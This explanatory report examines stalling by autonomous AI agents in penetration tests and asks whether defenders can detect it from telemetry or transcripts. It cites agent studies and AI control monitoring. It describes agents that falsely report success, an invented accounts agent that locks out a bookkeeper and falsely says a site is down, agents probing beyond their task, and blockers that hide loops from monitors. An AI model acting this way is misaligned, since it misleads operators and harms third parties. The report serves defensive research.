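# Stalling behaviour of autonomous AI agents as a signal for defenders

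## What counts as a stall, and what can a defender see of one?

A stall is a sustained period in which an autonomous AI agent makes no progress towards its goal. A stuck agent may repeat an action that has already failed, guess large numbers of passwords or file names, explore systems outside its task, give up, or falsely report success. Several of these behaviours cause errors on somebody's computers, and network defenders have long treated errors as a possible sign of attack. How far they can treat an agent's errors the same way depends on what counts as a stall and who can see one.

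### The agent and its harness

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling ordinary software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a search engine. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tools the model requests, keeps the agent's memory and sets its limits. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists further duties, including choosing what the model sees, recovering from failures and deciding when a run may stop.

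*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

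Feedback therefore reaches the model as more text. An error message goes into the next prompt just as a useful result would, and nothing in the cycle forces the next action to differ from the last. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the fragments of words a model reads and writes). An agent that keeps requesting tools but gains nothing from them will run until it reaches a limit, if one is set.

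Sometimes the fault lies in the harness. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) defines an "infinite agentic loop" as a structural failure in which a feedback path in the software keeps triggering costly actions without an effective bound. In one of its examples, the program calls the model, adds the exchange to the message history and calls the model again for as long as the model keeps requesting web searches. A programmer can fix this by capping the number of rounds. The cap would also shorten a stall, but it wouldn't fix the model's failure to change course.

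### Where a stall begins

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful definition of a stall in penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers needed to decide when a testing agent had failed through its own behaviour. They count a run as stalled if it fails after a long stretch in which the agent makes no new finding and never switches to a substantially different approach. Swapping one username, path, wordlist (a file of likely names or passwords) or command option for another does not count as a different approach.

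That last condition matters most, because a simpler test that looks only for identical actions misses some stalls. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports a joint testing exercise, uses a test of this kind, in which a program flags an agent that calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments several turns running. The test is easy to run and gives the same answer whoever runs it. It also catches loops, the stalls in which one action or one short cycle of actions recurs. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded a clear example, a research agent that called a web search tool with faulty arguments, received an error and sent the same faulty call again and again. But an agent that tries five hundred different passwords never makes the same call twice, so this test misses it. Lovelace and colleagues use the term "fixation" for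 this pattern, in which the agent sticks with a failed tactic and changes only the details.

The broader definition requires judgement. Lovelace and colleagues labelled stalls by reading the last part of each transcript, with no fixed number of steps, and they concede that deciding whether two actions share a broader approach is not fully objective. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) gives a similar decision to a language model, which is instructed to count an agent as stuck if, among other things, it enters an error loop or fails to make meaningful progress for several steps. A person or a model still has to decide what counts as meaningful progress.

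A new username is sometimes a real change of approach, for example after the agent has found a list of staff. The definition covers this case because the list is itself a new finding, so the stall ended when the agent found it, before the first new guess.

Slow progress is harder to distinguish from a stall. An agent that reads sixty web pages and takes one small fact from each is slow, but it has not stalled, because it is still finding new information. Lovelace and colleagues themselves describe some long runs as stalled because the agent kept returning to the same two services without ever breaking in, even though it had new evidence each time. Under a strict reading of "no new finding", those runs would not count as stalls.

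Retrying also makes sense when the failure gives some reason to expect a different result next time. If a command times out because the network dropped the connection or the server was restarting, it may well succeed a minute later, which is why ordinary software retries. A message that the password is wrong justifies at most another try or two, in case of a typing error.

Some runs hit the budget limit while the agent is still making progress. Lovelace and colleagues don't count these as reasoning failures, but an observer may be unable to tell them from stalls at the point where they are cut off. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. An observer who had stopped those runs at 10 million might easily have concluded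 that the agents were stuck. But AISI also expects that, past some point, extra steps only prolong runs in which the model has taken a fruitless approach. A long run without success is therefore poor evidence of a stall, and one has to look at what the agent was doing in its last steps.

### Two places to watch from

The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, can easily check its last steps in the transcript, which contains the instructions, tool calls, tool outputs and usually some of the model's reasoning. The owner of a target, meaning any system that the agent approaches, can't see those steps and has only telemetry, the records that a defender collects from networks, computers and accounts. A stall appears in telemetry as failed logins, refused connections and error codes.

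Transcripts also have gaps. In the exchange Bolin prints, OpenAI's service returns the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so the operator's copy of the reasoning is only partial. A transcript also covers only what passes through the harness. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single shell command can set off activity that monitoring inside the application never records. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division among existing tools. Those that log prompts, responses and declared tool calls miss effects outside the agent's framework, while those that log a computer's low-level activity lack the context needed to interpret it. Both teams describe the machine on which the agent runs. The owner of a distant target sees only the traffic that reaches it and none of the prompts.

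Suppose a company asks its accounts agent to download March's invoices from a supplier's website. The supplier changed the account's password last week, and nobody updated the agent's copy. The login page shows the same message for every kind of failure: the username or password is wrong. (Many sites do this on purpose, since a more exact message would help an attacker.) The two records of that morning might read as follows.

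| Time | Operator's transcript | Supplier's telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent enters the stored username, "payables", and the stored password. The page returns its error message. | One failed login for "payables" |
| 09:01 | The agent enters the same password twice more, noting a possible typing error. Same message. | Two failed logins, same account, same address |
| 09:02–09:07 | The agent tries 27 variants of the old password, noting each time that another variant may work. Same message. | Seven failed logins; the site locks the account, then refuses 20 further attempts |
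| 09:08–09:10 | The agent tries ten of the variants again under the username "billing". Same message. | Ten attempts on an account that does not exist |
| 09:11 | The agent reports that the supplier's website is out of service. | No entry |

The finding from the first failure is that the stored password no longer works, and the next two attempts are a fair retry. From 09:02 the agent is in a stall, specifically a fixation. Trying a new username at 09:08 does not end the stall, because the agent is still guessing variants of the old password. Asking the operator for help would have been a different approach. The case is invented but plausible, since one of the agents that Lovelace and colleagues tested kept guessing at a remote login for roughly ten cycles.

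The operator can follow all of this, including the false report at the end, which leaves no trace on the supplier's side. But the operator cannot see the lock. The supplier's site checked only ten of the forty attempts against a real password, and after the tenth even the correct one would have failed. The transcript also doesn't show that the lock has shut out the company's human bookkeeper. If the agent had written a short script to make its guesses, the transcript might hold a single tool call where the supplier's log has 37 entries.

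The supplier sees a burst of failed logins from one address. It does not know about the invoices, the outdated password or the language model that chose the guesses. It probably cannot tell a loop from a fixation, because a well-built site does not store the wrong passwords people type, so thirty attempts with one password look the same in its log as thirty attempts with different passwords. An intruder's agent, a password-guessing script or a clerk who kept retrying could have produced much the same entries.

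Who holds the transcript also depends on who operates the agent. A company can read the transcript if its own agent misbehaves, but when an attacker operates the agent, the victim is in the supplier's position. A firm that sells access to the model may be able to inspect the attacker's prompts, but nobody on the defending side can if the attacker runs a downloadable model on private hardware.

### Signatures, anomalies and false alarms

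An intrusion detection system is software that searches telemetry for signs of attack. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) is the standard guidance on such systems, written for NIST, the US standards agency. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft. Two detection methods matter most for stalls. Signature detection compares events with patterns from known attacks, such as the identifying name that a common password-guessing program includes in its requests. Anomaly detection flags departures from a profile of normal activity.

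Signature detection would probably miss the accounts agent, which works through an ordinary browser. An anomaly detector would have a good chance of catching it if the "payables" account normally logs in once a month, almost always successfully, and now makes thirty attempts in a few minutes. The alarm would show only that the morning's activity was unusual, so the supplier would have to find out why.

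A defender can use three quantities to judge how far to trust such an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that set off an alarm, which *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes as Pr(A | ¬I), the probability of an alarm A given no intrusion I. The base rate, Pr(I), is the share of all sessions that are hostile. Precision, Pr(I | A), is the share of alarms that come from hostile sessions.

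A detector with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision, because when hostile sessions are rare enough, even a small fraction of the harmless ones can produce most of the alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this warning to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson and complains that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" rate has to be. With stalls, whether an alarm counts as true also depends on what it is taken to mean. An alarm over the forty failed logins would be correct as a sign that some client was stuck, but not as a sign that the supplier was under attack.

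The corresponding tool for operators is the transcript monitor, a program or model that checks an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, for signs of trouble. Zheng and colleagues caught their looping research agent this way. Their software detected unusual resource use and passed the trace to a second language model, which identified the persistent tool error.

Transcript monitors are part of AI control, the effort to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends treating the model much like an untrusted insider, with restricted access, logging and anomaly detection, and having a monitor that uses little compute pass the most suspicious cases to a more capable one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026)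 describes a working system of this kind, in which probes of the model's internal activity come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and finally people.

Monitoring agents involves some of the same methods as network defence, and the same problem of false alarms. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists event loggers and anomaly detectors among the monitors that developers can apply to a system's inputs, outputs or written reasoning. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documentation warns customers that a flag calls for review and does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions, and that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

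Whether stalling can serve as a signal therefore depends on whether stuck agents behave differently from agents making progress, whether the defender, who may have a transcript but often has only telemetry, can see the difference, and whether it separates hostile agents from harmless ones. The supplier's log would show a defender that something had gone wrong that morning, but the defender could not tell from forty failed logins whether they came from an intruder or a bookkeeping agent with an old password.

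## How often do stuck agents repeat themselves, and in what forms?

The most detailed counts of stalling come from security tests, in which researchers give agents puzzles to solve or practice machines to break into, then analyse the transcripts. The share of failed runs that involved repetition ranges from zero to two-thirds, largely because the researchers counted different things. The models that the researchers identified came out between 2023 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

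### Identical actions

The strictest count comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports the joint exercise by government AI safety institutes whose repetition test appeared above. Testers from Britain, the European Union and Australia ran two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on capture-the-flag puzzles, where the solver must find a hidden string by breaking into or decoding something. The baseline was ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles, 40 of them at a professional level. The report calls the models only E and F, but it came out in January 2026, so they probably date from 2025 or earlier.

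The testers' program flagged 28.9% of Model E's attempts and 12.4% of Model F's when the threshold was three identical calls in a row. These are percentages of all attempts, including successful ones.

The figures could overstate or understate the number of loops. The program doesn't check whether the repeated action failed. In the example Seah and colleagues give, the agent types "HEAD NORTH" three times, apparently in a text adventure, where going north three times may well be correct. The program also misses loops that alternate between two commands, because neither command is repeated immediately.

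A second measure looked at the agent's written reasoning. The program compared each reasoning step with the one before, using Jaccard similarity, which divides what two texts share by everything that appears in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Seah and colleagues call reasoning stagnant if the similarity exceeds 75%. If one counts words, "try the admin password again" and "try the admin login again" share four of their six distinct words, or 67%, which is below the threshold. Changing one word in a note of twenty different words leaves 19 of 21 shared, or 90%. The measure therefore detects long passages that the agent repeats almost word for word, but misses plans that it rephrases.

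By this measure, 55.3% of Model E's attempts contained stagnant reasoning, against 3.6% of Model F's. At least 26% of Model E's attempts therefore had stagnant reasoning without three identical calls in a row, which suggests that a monitor with access to the reasoning could catch stalls that a check on actions would miss. Part of the gap between the two measures may come from their thresholds, since two similar thoughts count as stagnation but an action has to occur three times. The difference between the models may also be partly stylistic, if Model E tends to open every step with the same stock phrases.

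How often an agent loops depends on its harness as well as its model. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) compared six penetration-testing systems on practice machines. Three were plain chat models: GPT-4 (2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025). The other three, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, split the work among several modules that all ran on GPT-4. The researchers recorded "stuck in loop" as a reason for failure at a rate of 50% for AutoAttacker and 0% for the other five. Three of those five used the same GPT-4, so the model alone can't explain AutoAttacker's loops. The researchers attribute 68% of looping and related failures to chains of prompts with no clear instruction to stop, and most of the rest to modules that did not share what they had already done.

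Even a system with a looping rate of 0% could waste attempts. The researchers also found that all six systems failed to start with an efficient way of guessing passwords, at rates between 40% and 70%, which led to redundant attempts.

A harness can also hide a model's tendency to loop. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a server with three weak services: a web shop, a remote login with an easily guessed password and an open file store. If three replies in a row began with the same 200 characters, the harness prompted the model to stop repeating itself and move on. It also intervened when an agent spent three rounds on the same service. Erdem's category for runs stuck in a loop stayed empty across all 400 runs, but this is weak evidence of how often the models would loop without those interventions.

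### The same idea in new forms

A wider definition of repetition gives much higher rates. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three penetration-testing systems 20 tasks, each involving a publicly known vulnerability. Each system attempted every task three times with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025). Of the 360 runs, 291 failed. Two of the researchers read the failed transcripts and counted a mistake as repeated when an agent returned to an action, assumption or strategy that had already proved wrong in the same run. They found repeated mistakes in 66.7% of the failed runs.

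That figure is compatible with the 12.4% and 28.9% from the joint exercise. Yu and colleagues counted a run if the agent returned to a disproved idea even once, however many steps later and in whatever form, and they excluded successful runs. Their label requires judgement, but the two readers, working separately, agreed on it in 88% of cases in a trial set of 60 transcripts.

The share of failed runs with repeated mistakes varied with both the software and the model. With the newer model, it fell from 75.9% to 39.0% in PentestAgent and from 85.1% to 64.6% in EnIGMA, but rose from 51.8% to 82.2% in PentestGPT, where a person carries out the commands that the model proposes.

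In 56.0% of failed runs, the agent lost track of the assigned vulnerability and worked on side issues, and in three-quarters of those runs it also repeated mistakes. An agent that changes task in this way can seem to be trying a new approach when it is still stalled. After a series of timeouts, for example, EnIGMA began checking the connection and guessing at protocols, and never returned to the attack.

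In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues sorted failures by type instead of counting repeats. They read 200 transcripts of failed attempts, 40 from each of five systems, which they tested with GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025). In 16% of the failures, the agent committed too early to one line of attack and missed easier ones. In 12%, it kept surveying the target and never attacked. In another 18%, it forgot something it had found, such as a password, and had to search for it again or failed to log in without it.

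These shares are lower than the 66.7% partly because the categories add up to 100%, so each failure counts only once. An agent that lacked the right tool and also repeated itself might appear only under the missing tool. The shares suggest that stalling is a common way for such agents to fail, even with adequate tools and knowledge, but they don't measure how often agents repeat themselves.

Deng and colleagues also found that, on 13 practice machines, PentestGPT followed a path for 12.4 steps on average before changing course, compared with 5.1 for a redesigned agent they built to estimate the difficulty of each path. On one machine, PentestGPT obtained hashes, which are scrambled versions of the stored passwords, and tried to recover the originals by testing candidate passwords against them. It made 47 failed attempts with various wordlists and rules and never checked the login page for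 a different weakness, although it had one. A test for identical calls could have missed this fixation.

Counting distinct actions does not reliably measure progress either. Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of distinct tool messages rose by about 142%, but the model's average score fell by about 39%.

Some mistakes recur from one run to the next. Yu and colleagues found that in 35.7% of failed runs, the agent took a path that had already failed in another run of the same task. For instance, EnIGMA with GPT-5.1 attacked the same wrong registration page in its second and third runs. Because the runs were independent, the cause may be that the same model tends to make the same wrong guess about the same target, though the researchers blame poor use of past experience. Either way, when an attacker restarts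 a failed agent, the defender may well see the same mistaken requests again.

### Giving up and claiming success

Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed attempts, either by calling a tool for giving up or by stating that it could not continue. Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. On the harder set of puzzles, Model E hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of failed attempts, compared with 19% for Model F. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, so most of these long runs were probably stalls.

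An agent can repeat itself and give up in the same run. Seah and colleagues suspect that looping often led Model F to quit, and in one transcript the agent used the same words on consecutive turns to announce that it was giving up. Failed attempts were also longer, averaging 133 messages in the baseline runs, compared with 28 for successful ones.

Erdem's experiment gives the clearest comparison between models because every model had the same target, instructions and limit of 25 rounds. The runs took place in March 2026, when the models were already eight to twenty months old.

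| Outcome, in runs out of 100 | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (July 2025) | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into all three services | 61 | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Declared the job complete too soon | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Quit within three rounds | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Reached the round limit without finishing | 0 | 7 | 23 | 3 |
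| Ended early or failed amid provider errors | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models failed in different ways. Gemini's eight early exits came after a first scan reported that the server seemed to be down. GPT-4o mini tended to use up its rounds, but it also did so in another 49 runs after it had already broken into everything, so reaching the limit does not prove that a run failed. Claude's 39 failures came from an overload at Anthropic, which runs the model. An earlier draft of Erdem's paper mistook these errors for refusals to attack until a full audit of the logs corrected it, which shows that even an operator with complete records can misread why a run stopped.

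Qwen usually failed by falsely reporting success. In 52 runs it reported that the attack was complete while some services were still untouched, although it had broken into at least one service in 51 of those runs. Yu and colleagues found the same problem. The systems they tested reported 132 successes, but the researchers could confirm only 69, so at least 63 of the reports, nearly half, were unfounded. In one case the server responded to an attack with an error page, and PentestGPT continued as if its command had run.

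Seah and colleagues report a far higher figure, with "hallucinations" in 94.7% of failed attempts. But they count any incorrect, misleading or unjustified statement as a hallucination, and they also found hallucinations in 47.8% of successful attempts, so their figure doesn't measure the rate of false success.

### Which forms would a defender notice?

The table below sorts these forms by the traces they would leave. A stall is "loud" if a simple rule could pick it out.

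| Form of stall | In the target's telemetry | In the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Loud if the action reaches the target and fails there; silent if it fails on the agent's own machine | Loud, since a program can count identical calls |
| Variation on a failed tactic | Often loud, as errors pile up at one service | Quieter, since someone has to judge whether the approach has changed |
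| Bulk guessing | Very loud at a live login page; silent if the agent tests guesses against stolen hashes | Sometimes nearly silent, since one call can launch thousands of guesses |
| Repeated surveying | Loud if the agent keeps scanning; silent if it rereads results it already has | Moderately loud, though it can pass for thoroughness |
| Early stopping | Silent, since the traffic simply ends | Loud if the agent says that it is giving up |
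| False claim of success | Silent, since the claim goes only to the operator | Misleading until someone checks the claim against the evidence |

Guessing and scanning are the obvious behaviours to set an alarm for. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) provides practice networks for testing attacking agents, and in some of them a simulated defender reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins or noisy scans. This reflects what the designers think a defender would notice, but doesn't measure how often real defenders notice it.

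How easily defenders can notice a stall depends heavily on where the failed action takes place. In tests by Yu and colleagues, 74.2% of failed runs broke down while the agent was looking for the vulnerable part of the target or trying to trigger the vulnerability. Both stages normally involve sending requests to the target. In one run, EnIGMA mistook a monitoring program for a database tool and repeatedly asked the server for the database tool's pages under various names. A web server ordinarily logs a request for a missing page as an error, so these requests would probably have been easy to see.

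Other stalls happen entirely on the agent's own machine. EnIGMA also kept trying to apply the same faulty edit to a script, despite the software's instruction not to. PentestGPT's 47 attempts at the hashes would have caused no failed logins, because testing a guess against a hash doesn't involve the login page. One of the stalled runs that Lovelace and colleagues reviewed ended with the agent using a debugger, a tool for examining programs, to trace a number that was part of a web address. Model F called at least one nonexistent tool in 33% of its attempts, and such calls reach only the harness.

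Defenders may see more of an agent's failures once it runs commands on a machine it has broken into. If the owner logs commands and the agent hasn't moved the work elsewhere, the machine's records may show local loops that would have been invisible from outside.

Such records don't help when the agent just stops. Excluding the 39 Claude runs, 134 of Erdem's runs failed. In 101 of them, about three-quarters, the model ended the run itself by quitting or declaring the job complete. The other 33 reached the round limit. The harness broke up loops, which probably raised the share of runs the model ended, so it isn't a general rate. A defender waiting for a long burst of repeated failures would have found little in the runs the model ended, though they were still visible as attacks, since most of Qwen's had already broken into a service.

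The first limit on stalling as a signal is that when failed logins stop, the target's owner may be unable to tell whether the agent has given up, run out of budget or found another way in. An alarm that relies on repeated failure can detect only agents that keep failing where the defender can see them.

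## Why do agents repeat actions that have already failed?

A harness normally puts the error message from a failed action into the next prompt, so an agent that repeats the action has often just read that it failed. Researchers offer four explanations. The earlier result may have dropped out of the context, the text that the model reads before each step. The model may copy whatever appears most often in that text. A series of failures may keep the agent on one line of attack. Or the agent may have the evidence it needs but not use it to make a new plan. Several of these can happen in the same run, but they should leave different traces.

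### Lost records

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long contexts are expensive, so many harnesses replace older steps with a summary. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects repetition. Their main agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and solved programming puzzles through tool calls. They counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and received exactly the same result. With the full history in the context, 29.0% of runs looped. When the harness summarised all but the latest messages once the history passed 4,096 tokens, the share rose to 57.3%.

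To test whether the missing record caused the repeated calls, the researchers rebuilt 300 moments from such runs in two versions, one with the agent's latest completed call and its result, and one without. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Larger models also loop more when working from summaries. On tasks long enough to need a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with the full history and 61.9% with summaries.

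Lost records can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B looped in more than a quarter of runs when no records were missing. Even with summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. Adding a list of the actions already tried didn't help either, and the loop rate with the list was 62.7%.

Summaries increased exact repetition far more than any other kind. Exact repeats rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of actions, while near-repeats, such as the same call with a slightly different argument, fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. Losing the record of earlier actions could therefore explain why an agent scans the same ports twice, but it doesn't explain well why PentestGPT made 47 attempts at the same hashes with different wordlists and rules.

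### Copying from the context

In small models, the record of a failure can itself make repetition more likely. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a related tendency, which they call frequency bias. They used a game in which a model repeatedly presses one of ten buttons with unknown average payouts and tries to collect as much as possible. When they gave Gemma2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a history in which one button appeared again and again, it chose that button 96% of the time, even if the button paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time.

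The larger model had a different weakness, which the researchers call greediness. It settled early on the best button it had tried, and after 50 presses it had tried only about 65% of the buttons.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, looked for copying in failed tool calls, using six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The measure compares the probability P that the model writes a call before and after the harness records that the call failed:

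G = log P(call | earlier context) − log P(call | earlier context + failed call + error message)

If the model learns from the error, the second probability is lower and G is positive, but G was negative for all six models. On average, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded", and 83% of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying the text of the call, regardless of the message that followed. Neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. The models were even more likely to repeat a call after it had failed twice.

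This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose agent repeated itself far less when it could see the record. The results probably differ because Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones. The models were already unlikely to write these calls, so a record of failure could do little to make them less likely. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had chosen itself. When Gumaan let a model with half a billion parameters choose its own calls, the results agreed with theirs. Deleting failures from the history raised the share of failed actions that repeated an earlier failure from 31% to 80%. The model always wrote its most probable next token, so it made the same mistake when given the same context.

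The copying effect weakened as models grew, and Gumaan tested no large ones. It may therefore explain little about the strongest current agents.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggest a cause related to task difficulty. They studied models that write long chains of reasoning and sometimes repeat the same passage endlessly. On competition mathematics, one small model looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones.

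One proposed explanation is that a model may choose an easy step that it can always repeat because it can't identify the useful one. For example, if its training examples take the useful step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time, but the model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it spreads the 70% evenly among them. Each then has a probability of 14%, so returning to the start becomes the most probable choice. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the model can't distinguish between n harder ones, each of those gets (1 − p)/n. Researchers reproduced this behaviour in small models trained to find paths through artificial networks. Raising the temperature broke the loops, but the models still couldn't tell which step was useful.

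They did not test agents that attack computers. If the argument also applies to such agents, the easy step would be another scan or password guess, and the agents would loop most on well-defended targets, where the useful step is hardest to find.

### Staying on one branch

Depth-first search follows one path to its end, then turns back to try another. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes penetration-testing agents that don't turn back as caught in a "depth-first trap". Each failure adds text about the current line of attack to the context. The researchers think this anchors the model's attention there, so the agent keeps adjusting the attack when it should abandon it. They base this account on the agents' logs and did not measure attention directly.

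Agents may also repeat failed actions because a failed attempt often changes nothing they can observe. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tried to open a mechanical puzzle. When a joint would not move, the model's next observation was the same as its last, which gave it no new reason to try something else. A login page that shows one message for every kind of error could have the same effect.

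Li and colleagues built MazeRunner to avoid the trap. One agent plans, another runs commands, and a third reviews each failure to decide whether the plan was wrong, the command was faulty or an earlier step was missing. A database stores the tasks and clues. On five practice machines, with GPT-5.2 as the model, the full system completed 73.5% of the steps. Without the database it completed 58.8%. Without the reviewer it completed 51.5% and used over 80% more tokens. An agent caught in the trap would also use more tokens and complete fewer steps. But the reviewer also corrects commands and points out missed clues, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring.

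The researchers also labelled the failed runs of two other systems, Claude Code and PentestGPT-V2, and a run could have more than one label. They found planning errors in 55.0% of Claude Code's failed runs and forgotten clues in 25.0%. For PentestGPT-V2, the figures were 68.4% and 21.1%.

MazeRunner sometimes failed without staying on one branch, which is not a stall in the strict sense. On a Windows target called Garfield, it tried a series of well-known attacks, including guessing administrator passwords, and missed the unusual route that would have worked. Defenders could still notice this behaviour easily, since they are more likely to have signatures for well-known attacks.

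### Memory or planning?

Lovelace and colleagues tested whether these agents stall because they lose their findings, using two versions of PentestGPT. In the older version, separate sessions of a language model plan the attack, write the commands and condense the output, while a person runs each command without giving advice. The model was the open-weight Kimi K2.5, and the harness kept only about forty messages of the conversation.

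The newer version works without a person, and here it ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A supervisor chooses each task and an executor carries it out. Ordinary code saves every result in a database but shows the supervisor only a few recent ones. The system's developers had noticed that the supervisor sometimes kept surveying services it had already examined, and suggested both lost information and poor planning as causes.

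The researchers added a set of notes to each version. In the newer version, code copied every result into the notes, which the supervisor could consult before choosing a task. In the older version, the model made an extra call after each step to record new findings and dead ends, and the harness put these notes in front of the next output.

The notes did not improve outcomes. The newer system solved all three practice machines in every valid run, nine without notes and eight with them. On one machine, Tr0ll, it averaged 6.3 decisions with notes and 9.0 without. It never repeated a task there in either condition, so the notes had no repetition to prevent, and the difference may be chance. The researchers tried the notes on the older system only with the easiest machine, which it always solved even without them. It averaged 2.4 cycles either way, but the notes nearly tripled its reasoning time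 per cycle.

This is a weak test of memory because none of the stalled runs had notes. The case for planning as the explanation rests on the transcripts of those runs.

The older system stalled in all three of its runs on the two harder machines, Bob and Tr0ll, after completing seven to nine of 14 steps. On Bob, the agent could already run commands but lacked administrator rights. It spent about six cycles trying variations of one method to gain them and missed a chain of credentials that would have worked. In the first Tr0ll run, the password was the name of a file, but the agent mistook the file's contents for it. The agent then spent about ten cycles guessing passwords for SSH, a standard remote login service.

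The second Tr0ll run did involve forgetting. For roughly two-thirds of it, the agent kept re-examining the login service and a recording of network traffic as if it had never seen them. It then mistook part of a web address for a location in memory and spent the rest of the run on that mistake.

Lovelace and colleagues point out that all three transcripts contained findings that the agent failed to use, and conclude that planning was the main limit. But the harness discarded older messages, so a finding in the transcript may no longer have been in the model's context.

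Clearer evidence comes from three exploratory runs of the newer system on a longer target, Enigma, this time with Claude Opus 5 and no notes. All three used up their 60 decisions without gaining any access. Each run included 24 to 26 surveying tasks and 27 to 32 testing tasks. Two of the final records contain no attempts to exploit a weakness, although a crash had erased one such task from one run. The third contains four attempts, all unsuccessful. The supervisor never set the same task twice, so it was not simply forgetting its earlier work. It kept breaking its investigation of the same two services into smaller questions.

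A model can also work out what to do and then not do it. Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B calculate which button a standard formula recommended. It identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

None of this shows why the newer PentestGPT stopped stalling on the three practice machines, because the model, harness, memory system and degree of autonomy all changed at once. Each condition also had at most five runs. Solutions to all three machines are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

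### Different causes, different traces

The table lists the traces expected from each cause. These are inferred from the experiments, which did not examine the logs of real targets.

| Cause | Expected trace at the target | Harness change that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost record | The same request again, often after other activity | Keep more of the history, or block repeated calls |
| Copying | The same request several times in close succession | Describe the failure without quoting the call, or block repeated calls |
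| Anchoring | Many different requests to one service, failing in similar ways | Review failures, or limit the attempts on one tactic |
| Weak planning | Continued surveying and testing, with few serious attacks | No simple change; notes alone did not help |

Exact repetition is the easiest of these traces to remove, but removing it doesn't necessarily improve the agent. Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result. Repeated calls then ran in 5.7% of tasks, down from 57.3%. But the agent still proposed them in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before, and still solved only about 25%. If those calls had gone to someone else's server, its owner would have seen the loops almost disappear, while the agent's operator could still have found the repeated proposals in the transcript.

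Gumaan's blocker acts earlier, by preventing the model from writing a failed call a second time. Repeats fell from 31% of failed actions to 8%, and the model still solved 42% of its tasks. With this kind of blocker, even a transcript monitor would find few repeats. In one run, however, the agent stayed fixated on the same faulty call and kept making it with pieces of the error message added.

A defender can't solve this by looking for near-repeats instead, because near-repeats also occur in normal work. When Chen and colleagues' agent had its full history, near-repeats were more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed.

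## When does a blocked agent start probing beyond its task?

When they can't repeat a failed call, some agents widen their search. They look for a missing file in other folders, guess web addresses or try to give themselves a permission they lack. The search becomes out-of-scope probing when it reaches systems or data that the task did not cover. An everyday error can start it, even if nobody has asked the agent to attack anything.

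### Everyday errors

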